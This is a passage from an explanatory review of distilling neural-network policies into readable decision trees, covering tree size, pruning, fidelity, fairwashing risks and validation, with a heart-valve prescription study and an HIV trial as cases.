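| 10 | 91.2% | not reported |
| 12 | 95.4% | not reported |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

Increasing the tree's depth from 10 to 12 removes almost half of the disagreements. Going from 15 to 20 adds about 2,400 leaves and gains 0.4 percentage points.

Better features helped more than extra depth. With only the 14 raw observations, such as position and velocity, a depth-15 tree agreed with the network 78.2% of the time. Adding computed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9%. A tree needs many splits to approximate a distance from two sets of coordinates, but it needs only one to test a distance that is already a feature. Similarly, a hospital might get a smaller tree by adding a standard clinical score that combines several measurements.

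Farooq and Iqbal give the trees to a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events such as collisions, so nobody has to read 1,800 leaves. For human auditors, they suggest extracting the parts of the tree, 8 to 15 nodes in size, that lead to collision-prone leaves. A hospital could likewise extract only the paths that lead to surgery.

A much smaller tree was enough to imitate a network that controls a power grid. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree with 100 leaves to copy a network that chooses among 219 ways of rerouting electricity when lines come close to overloading. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test situations and one of the network's top three actions in 99.9%.

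The tree also outperformed the network, keeping the simulated grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and sometimes chose poor actions by chance, while the tree always made the same choice in the same situation and learned only from stressed states of the grid.

One of the tree's 100 leaves covers 89.6% of situations. The tree agrees with the network 78.3% of the time, and if the test situations are distributed in the same way, the other 99 leaves contribute at most 10.4 percentage points of that agreement. Always choosing the largest leaf's action would therefore agree with the network at least 67.9% of the time. A much larger model, a random forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total, agreed with the network only 63.3% of the time and kept the grid running just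 as well as the single tree.

The grid tree has a depth of 18, although a balanced tree with 100 leaves would need a depth of only 7. Such lopsided trees can be easy to read. If a policy prescribes surgery for anyone with at least one of seven complications, its tree has a depth of 7 but only eight leaves, and a doctor can use it as a checklist. A depth limit of 3 would allow eight leaves but rule out this tree.

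Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, compared balanced and lopsided trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions. The lopsided trees grow by adding each new question at the leaf whose choices differ most from the network's. Over 14 test days, lopsided trees with enough questions came closer to the network's performance than balanced trees of the same size. Mirrored trees can already be lopsided, because the penalty α removes questions that add too little agreement. For lopsided trees, the number of leaves is a better measure of size than depth.

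### Cutting a large tree down

An analyst can prune a large tree instead of growing a small one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, copied from networks that control simulated machines. The simplest pruning step merges two neighbouring leaves that prescribe the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing the actions it prescribes.

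Their most effective method counts how often the policy reaches each node and removes the least-used nodes in batches. It then runs the smaller tree and measures its reward. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing only half of it.

Pruning is limited by how much reward each step may lose and by an overall minimum reward. Suppose the original tree's reward is 200, each step may lower it by at most 10, and the minimum is 160. The first pruned tree must have a reward of at least 190. If its reward is 192, the next tree's must be at least 182. Small losses can add up over many steps, but the reward can't fall below 160.

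On most tasks, the reward declined slowly as leaves disappeared and then dropped sharply. Landing a simulated spacecraft was less orderly:

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

An analyst who stopped pruning when the reward collapsed at around 120 leaves would have missed a 32-leaf tree that performed much better. The large standard deviations suggest that some of the variation in reward is noise, so it makes sense to test several smaller trees after the first drop.

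Some policies don't fit into a readable tree. For a simulated swimmer, the copied tree matched the network's score. For a two-legged walker, the tree scored only 1,815 to the network's 3,917, even though it was allowed up to 1,024 leaves.

A rarely used branch, such as one that prescribes splenectomy, can still be crucial, but pruning by agreement would remove it early. To protect such a branch, the analyst can check the reward after each cut by scoring the pruned tree on the outcome matrix for the validation records.

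### Finding every worthwhile size

The penalty α is a convenient way to control tree size, but using it can miss useful trees. For the 400 invented households whose strawberry prices depend on home ownership and age, the best trees with zero, one, two and three questions make 200, 160, 100 and 0 errors. Each extra question reduces errors, so a shop might reasonably choose any of the four trees.

But no value of α produces the one-question tree. It beats the tree with no questions only if α is below 0.2, and it beats the three-question tree only if α is above 0.4. For the two-question tree, these limits are 0.25 and 0.5. As α rises, the solution therefore jumps from three questions to none. To find the trees in between, the analyst has to limit the number of questions directly.

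A tree is Pareto-optimal if no other tree is better on one measure, such as accuracy, without being worse on the other, such as simplicity. All four household trees qualify. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for a set of such trees at once. A randomised search builds trees question by question and keeps the best ones it finds at different levels of simplicity. A logic solver then looks for a slightly better tree near each one, replaces the original if it finds one, and repeats the check.

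The guarantee is only local, because a better tree could lie outside the range the solver checks. In exchange, the method returned results on larger problems where an earlier method with a global guarantee returned none. The two methods' results were close on smaller problems. The trees in these experiments had at most five questions, far fewer than a depth-7 tree can have.

Their measure of simplicity can also take into account which features a tree uses. The analyst gives each feature a weight for how understandable it is. Each question scores its feature's weight, and each unused question scores one more than the highest weight. Suppose a hospital allows seven questions and gives clinical measurements a weight of 3 and numbers derived from notes a weight of 1, so that an unused question scores 4:

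| Tree | Simplicity score |
|---|---|
| Three clinical questions | 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25 |
| Four clinical questions | 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 |
| Two clinical questions and one about the notes | 4 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 23 |

At equal accuracy, the hospital would prefer a tree with four clinical questions to a tree with three questions, one of them about the notes. That seems right for the heart valve tree, where one obscure split makes the tree harder to read than an extra question about blood pressure would.

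### Whether people understand the tree

Leaf counts are easy to obtain but measure comprehension only indirectly. Van Puyvelde and colleagues assume that trees with fewer nodes are easier to interpret. Ringer and Tokic count leaves but acknowledge that people may find a larger tree with clear features more readable than a smaller one. They call for user studies.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, designed a more direct test for copies of game-playing networks. Participants see a game situation and the simple model, and predict which action the agent would take. In a second task, they watch clips of the original and the copy and rate, on a five-point scale, how much they trust each one's decisions. The first task is more relevant to a hospital, because people can trust a tree that they misread.

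The models in that study use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the game's images, so their splits are as obscure as those based on clinical notes. Qian and colleagues had a language model explain the simple models in plain English. That may help participants, but a fluent description of an obscure number can be wrong. Asking people to predict the agent's actions would reveal such errors only if the researchers also compared the predictions with what the agent did.

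A useful experiment would give doctors prescription trees with 8, 32 and 128 leaves, all fitted to the same network, and measure the doctors' speed and errors on several tasks. The difficulty of finding one patient's prescription should depend mostly on the length of the path. Auditors need to find unsafe rules, which requires searching the whole tree and should get harder with every leaf. A tree with 128 leaves might therefore be fine for looking up a prescription but hopeless for auditing.

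### Choosing a size

The right size depends on how the hospital will use the tree. If staff have to memorise it, four leaves may be the limit, as in the septic shock policy. If software applies the tree and a committee reviews it once a year, several dozen leaves may be acceptable. The hospital should set both the size limit and the largest loss in outcomes it would accept before it sees the results.

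The analyst can then fit the best tree of each size and measure it on records that played no part in the fitting. Here is an invented example for spleen injuries:

| Leaves | Agreement with the network | Extra deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 32 | 94% | 1.2 |
| 128 | 96% | 1.0 |

Suppose the difference in deaths between any two of these trees has a standard error of 0.6. The eight-leaf tree then clearly beats the four-leaf tree, but is not clearly different from the larger ones. If the tree will replace the network, eight leaves are the sensible choice. If doctors will use the tree to explain a network that stays in service, agreement with the network matters more, and raising it from 90% to 94% may justify 32 leaves. The analyst should then check the chosen tree on new records, because picking the best-looking of several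 trees overstates its performance.

Sometimes no tree within the size limit is good enough. Better features are then worth trying first, because they helped so much with the drones. The hospital could also allow a few oblique splits that combine two familiar measurements, or keep the network and extract only the paths that lead to its riskiest prescriptions.

The preprint by Bertsimas and colleagues doesn't report results by depth or the number of leaves for the mirrored trees, so it is unclear whether a deeper spleen tree would recover the roughly 23% of the network's gain that the mirrored trees lose, or whether three levels would be enough to match the strawberry prices. Testing other tree sizes would not require training new networks, since every tree can use the same prescriptions as labels.

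## What a close copy can be relied on for

If a tree agrees with a network on 95% of new patients, a doctor can use the tree to guess what the network will prescribe for the next similar patient. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the tree shows why the network prescribes as it does, which hospitals usually want to know if they keep the network. It also doesn't guarantee that the tree prescribes good treatments, which hospitals need if they replace the network with the tree.

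### Explaining a network that stays in service

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued against using imperfect copies to explain black box models in *Please stop explaining black box models for high stakes decisions*, first posted in 2018. An imperfect copy gives a different output from the original model in some cases, and it may use different features even where their outputs match.

Suppose a network prescribes surgery based on a weighted sum of blood pressure, age and six laboratory values, and does not use pulse. If pulse correlates with that sum more strongly than any single measurement in it does, a small tree may split on pulse and match the network's prescriptions for 950 of 1,000 patients. A doctor reading the tree would wrongly conclude that a slower pulse would change the network's prescription. The tree would also tend to mispredict the network's prescriptions for patients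 on drugs that slow the heart.

A tree can suggest how the network works, but the evidence has to come from testing the network itself. For example, an analyst with access to the network can check whether its prescriptions depend on a patient's pulse by changing the pulse in the record and running the network again.

Someone could also pick a copy in order to mislead. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, trained a random forest on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of people with a positive prediction differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

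(1 − β) × disagreement + β × gap between men and women + λ × number of rules

A higher β favours lists that look fairer. The selected list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender second in importance among the forest's features and last among the list's.

A few disagreements can hide much of a gap in approval rates. If a network approves 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, the gap is 13 points. A tree that rejects 35 of the approved men and otherwise copies the network has a gap of 6 points and a fidelity of 96.5%. If one group has only 100 of the 1,000 people, changing seven decisions can also narrow the gap by 7 points, with a fidelity of 99.3%.

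Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack on four datasets and four kinds of black box. Simple models with less than half of the black box's unfairness agreed with it on more than 92% of people in the census data, 96% in bank marketing, 90% in credit default and 81% in predictions of reoffending. The credit result is less impressive because the black boxes there had gaps of at most 4 points. The misleading models had similar fidelity on people outside the group that the attack targeted, so an auditor can't rely on a drop in fidelity to detect them.

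Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness among all simple models that reach a given fidelity. If trees with 92% agreement can have gaps anywhere from 2 to 15 points, no single tree is good evidence of the network's gap. Features raise a similar problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani, in 2020 work that Aïvodji and colleagues mention, examined whether readable models with innocuous features can closely match a black box that uses very different ones.

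These attacks need a dishonest explainer, but a tree fitted honestly can also leave out part of the policy. The objective for a mirrored tree rewards only agreement and small size, and the resulting tree can still drop a rare treatment.

An auditor who can run the network can measure a gap in prescriptions between groups without a tree, by running the network on the records and counting its prescriptions for each group. Relying on the tree is most dangerous when the auditor can see only the tree.

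### When the tree replaces the network

Most of these objections disappear if the hospital retires the network, because the tree then has no hidden model to misrepresent. The rule list with the 5.8-point gap is misleading as an explanation of the forest, but if a company used that list to make its decisions, the gap in its decisions on those records would be 5.8 points.

Fidelity then matters only as a way to find a good tree. Where the tree disagrees with the network, it may be better, as seems to have happened with the tree that kept a simulated power grid running longer. It may also be seriously wrong, so the network's test results can't replace testing the tree. The hospital has to validate the tree itself on patients whose data weren't used to fit or choose it, and compare it with current practice and with the best single treatment.

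### Validating a heart valve tree

*Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* (December 2025) illustrates how hard this is, even for a tree with six leaves. The team includes Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou, but here they trained a policy tree directly, without a neural network. The data covers 1,779 patients from a hospital network in Connecticut, of whom 250 (14.05%) needed a pacemaker after the procedure.

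The team fitted trees to 20 random divisions of the data and took the 30 that did best on their test patients. Removing duplicates left 13 trees. The team narrowed these to three, then chose the one most consistent with current medical insight. This tree first splits patients by whether they already have a conduction defect, a fault in the heart's electrical signalling. Later splits use measurements of the valve and heart, and the patient's weight.

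The team built the outcome matrix with an unusual setting, a minimum treatment probability of 1, so p in the doubly robust formula is always 1. The entry for the valve a patient received is then ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, the recorded outcome. This avoids entries like 3.10 but also removes the reweighting that makes the estimate doubly robust. The correction now removes only a share of the outcome model's error, equal to the true probability of getting that valve. For the Evolut valve, which 27% of patients received, that share is about a quarter on average.

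To avoid relying on estimated outcomes in the evaluation, the team compared recorded outcomes within each leaf. These are the numbers of patients in the test half who needed a pacemaker:

| Leaf | Tree prescribes | Pacemakers with Sapien | Pacemakers with Evolut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sapien | 14 of 64 | 7 of 19 |
| B | Evolut | 13 of 63 | 8 of 31 |
| C | Evolut | 26 of 76 | 1 of 14 |
| D | Evolut | 3 of 62 | 1 of 20 |
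| E | Evolut | 1 of 33 | 0 of 21 |
| F | Sapien | 34 of 342 | 21 of 144 |

The method assumes that everyone in a leaf would have had the pacemaker rate of those who got the prescribed valve. In leaf C, that means 90 × 1/14 = 6.4 pacemakers instead of the actual 27. Adding up all six leaves gives about 101 pacemakers instead of 129, a reduction of 21.5%. The study's headline figure of 26% pools these patients with the training half, where the reduction was 35%.

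About three quarters of the reduction in the test half comes from the 14 patients in leaf C. One more pacemaker among them would have lowered the overall reduction from 21.5% to 17%. When the team resampled the test patients, the 95% interval ran from about 4% to 38%. Even this interval is too optimistic, because the team had used results on these patients to choose the tree. Its reduction was the largest of the 13 trees, and the other 12 averaged 10.8% on their own test patients.

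The comparison within leaves also replaces the outcome model with the strong assumption that patients in the same leaf who got different valves would have fared alike if they had got the same one. Six of the ten features that best predicted which valve a patient got differed significantly between the two groups of patients, and the tree splits on only one of those six.

The team then applied the tree to 151 patients from a hospital in Greece and reported a 16% reduction in the pacemaker rate, from 6.62% to 5.52%. Only ten of these patients needed a pacemaker, so the reduction amounts to fewer than two pacemakers. The Greek totals also imply that two of the three Evolut patients in leaf C needed a pacemaker, compared with one of the four Sapien patients, the opposite of the American pattern.

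By the same method, giving every Greek patient a Sapien valve would have led to a pacemaker rate of about 3.6%, lower than the tree's. In the American test half, the tree did better than giving everyone a Sapien (11.4% against 13.8%), almost entirely because of leaf C. Seven patients are too few to refute leaf C's recommendation, but the Greek data don't confirm it either. The team calls for a randomised trial.

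### Different trees that score about equally well

The chosen valve tree prescribes the same valve as each of the other 12 trees for 71–85% of patients. All three finalists agree for only 70.4% of patients, so for about three patients in ten, the recommended valve depends on which of three plausible trees the doctors preferred. On the chosen tree's test patients, the finalists' estimated reductions were 13%, 21.5% and 27%, although the other two finalists had been trained on some of those patients.

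Such ties are common when features overlap. Several of the valve features measure the size of the same opening, so adding or removing a few patients from the training half can change which one the tree uses. A different split near the top then changes every group below it. And if both treatments have similar estimated outcomes for many patients, trees that assign those patients different treatments will still score about the same.

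Two trees can also have different splits but lead to the same prescriptions. In the example with 400 households, one perfect tree splits first on home ownership and another splits first on age, but both assign every household the same price. An analyst has to compare two trees' prescriptions, not just their splits, to tell whether they are different policies.

Mirrored trees have an additional source of variation, because each one copies a different network. Bertsimas and colleagues report how much the trees' prescriptions varied for two of their six decisions. The figures are average standard deviations of a patient's prescriptions across 25 models:

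| Decision | Networks | Mirrored trees |
|---|---|---|
| Heart valve | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Heart valve, with notes | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Liver surgery | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Liver surgery, with notes | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A value of 0.46 means that two randomly chosen mirrored trees prescribe different valves for at least 42% of patients, compared with 50% if each tree's choice were a coin toss. With that much variation, a doctor shouldn't take any one of these trees as a general account of which patients need which valve.

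The liver trees seem far more stable, but this is partly because so many of them assign every patient the same treatment. Stability is a good sign only if the trees still distinguish between patients.

### Causal distillation trees

*Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2026) develops a form of distillation that deals with stability directly. Its causal distillation trees are used to look for subgroups of people who respond differently to a treatment. The teacher estimates each person's treatment effect, which is the expected outcome with the treatment minus that without it. The student tree copies these estimates, whereas a mirrored tree copies only choices.

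The method has four steps:

1. Divide the records at random into a training part and an estimation part.
2. Fit the teacher on the training part, and estimate each person's effect with a model that didn't train on that person.
3. Fit an ordinary greedy tree to the estimated effects. Its leaves are the subgroups.
4. In each subgroup, use the estimation part to calculate the average outcome of treated people minus that of untreated people.

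In a randomised trial, the difference in outcomes between treatment groups within a leaf is a fair estimate of that subgroup's treatment effect even if the teacher was wrong, because the outcomes used for the estimate played no role in building the tree. The valve study also compared outcomes within leaves, but doctors chose each patient's valve, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The teacher helps mainly by smoothing out noise. Individual responses vary a lot for reasons the features don't capture, which makes the thresholds of a directly fitted tree unstable. Huang and colleagues analyse a case where the effect changes smoothly with one feature and the teacher's errors average zero. The variance of the threshold is then proportional to the noise variance raised to the power 10/3. A teacher that halves the noise variance therefore gives a threshold variance about a tenth that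 of a hypothetical tree fitted to each person's true effect, which nobody can observe.

The estimated subgroups also provably converge to the best ones as the number of people grows. If the teacher's error is negligible, halving the error in a threshold takes about eight times as many people when the effect changes smoothly, and about twice as many when it jumps at the threshold.

The proof requires the teacher's estimates to converge to the true effects, and each split to have a single best threshold. At every step, a feature that defines the subgroups must improve the fit clearly more than one that doesn't. The 400 households would violate this last condition if their prices were treatment effects, because marriage looks more useful at first than home ownership or age. A greedy tree can then fail even with unlimited data. The proof concerns squared errors in treatment effects, so it doesn't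 cover mirrored trees, which copy labels.

To choose a teacher, Huang and colleagues measure how similar the subgroups remain when they resample the data. Their subgroup similarity index compares two trees. For each subgroup in either tree, it takes all pairs of people whose first member is in that subgroup, and divides the number of pairs that both trees put in the same subgroup by the number that at least one tree does. It then averages these ratios over the subgroups of both trees.

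Suppose one tree divides six patients into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. To score the subgroup {1, 2}, we count pairs starting from each of its patients. Both trees put patients 1 and 2 together, which gives two shared pairs. The first tree also puts each of them with patient 3, which adds two pairs that the second tree lacks. Two of the four pairs are shared, so the score is 2/4 = 0.50. The other three subgroups score 0.22, 0.67 and 0.43, and the index is 0.45. Identical subgroups would score 1.

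Two trees with no splits would also score 1, which is the problem with the liver trees. Huang and colleagues avoid this by comparing unpruned trees of the same depth. They acknowledge that a teacher can be stable and still wrong, because the index measures variance, not bias. The index also does not account for which treatment each subgroup would get, so anyone using it for prescriptions should also measure agreement on treatments.

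In the simulations, 500 simulated people were randomly assigned to treatment or no treatment, and the treatment's effect depended on thresholds in two of ten features. Trees distilled from flexible tree-based teachers found the right features and thresholds more accurately than the competing methods. Trees fitted without such a teacher often split on irrelevant features. One deliberately unsuitable teacher, which couldn't represent sudden jumps, led to poor thresholds, but it also had the lowest similarity scores, so the selection procedure would have rejected it. These tests favour the method somewhat, since a small tree can represent the true subgroups exactly.

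Huang and colleagues then applied the method to 1,056 participants in an HIV trial that compared zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus zalcitabine. A good outcome meant avoiding AIDS, death and a 50% fall in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The combination raised the share of people with a good outcome by 13 percentage points overall. The tree split on body weight, previous antiretroviral treatment and the count of CD8 cells, another immune cell. People with a CD8 count below 810 and a weight below 70.9 kg seemed not to benefit, while among those with higher CD8 counts and less previous treatment, the share with a good outcome rose by 22–23 points.

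The features make medical sense, and distilled trees repeatedly used the same ones when Huang and colleagues resampled the data. The effect sizes are less certain. The standard error is 2.7 points for the whole trial, so it would be about 9 points for a subgroup of 100 people. A gain of 22 points would be only about one standard error above the average.

### What to do about disagreements

If the network stays in service, software can run the tree alongside it and flag every patient on whom the two disagree. The doctor then knows when the tree's explanation doesn't apply. If a tree for spleen patients disagreed with its network on 8% of new patients, surgeons would review 80 cases per 1,000. But agreement doesn't show that the other 920 prescriptions are right, because the tree learned from the network and can copy its mistakes.

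If the tree replaces the network, disagreement among several good trees is a more useful warning. For the valve decision, all three finalist trees agree on 70% of patients. A hospital could follow the trees for those patients and leave the other 30% to its heart specialists.

Another option is to let the tree handle some patients and leave the rest to the black box. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, argue that users can't rely on local approximations of a black box, because users typically don't know how accurate an approximation is or where it holds. In their trees, each leaf either gives an answer or defers to the black box. When a leaf gives an answer, the path to it explains the decision exactly, because the tree itself made it.

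Their simplest method starts with an ordinary tree. A leaf defers if

black box's errors + λ × people in the leaf < tree's errors

where λ is the price of leaving a person without a readable explanation. Suppose a leaf has 100 people, the tree is wrong about 20 of them and the black box about 8. With λ = 0.10 the leaf defers, because 8 + 10 is less than 20. With λ = 0.15 it doesn't, because 8 + 15 is more than 20.

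A mirrored tree's labels are the network's own prescriptions, so the network makes no errors and the rule simplifies: a leaf defers to the network whenever its disagreement rate exceeds λ. If three leaves have 700, 200 and 100 patients and agreement rates of 98%, 90% and 60%, the tree disagrees with the network on 14 + 20 + 40 = 74 patients. With λ = 0.20, only the last leaf defers. The tree then decides for 900 patients, and the combined policy differs from the network for 34 of them.

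This version still gives all disagreements equal weight. A hospital could instead use the outcome matrix and defer when the network's prescriptions improve a leaf's average estimated outcome by more than a set amount. That would protect a small group who benefit greatly from splenectomy, if the estimates for them are reliable.

Schwartz and colleagues compared the simple conversion with two methods that take deferral into account while building the tree. Across 15 datasets, the three methods' error rates were within 0.6 percentage points of one another on average. The two deferral-aware methods did better on artificial data where the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others. In an image-recognition test, a depth-8 tree matched the accuracy of a more opaque model while answering 57% of cases itself. All these tasks had known correct answers, which treatment decisions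 lack.

Tsiourvas's 2025 thesis, *Optimization in Deep Learning*, proposes a different hybrid. Each person follows a readable path to a leaf, where a linear formula combines the original features with numbers computed by a neural network. Everyone gets a partial explanation, but the last step is opaque, much like the mirrored trees' splits on clinical notes. With deferral, some patients get a complete explanation and others get none. Those without one will often have unusual combinations of injuries or illnesses, and these may be the cases where doctors most want to know the reasons.
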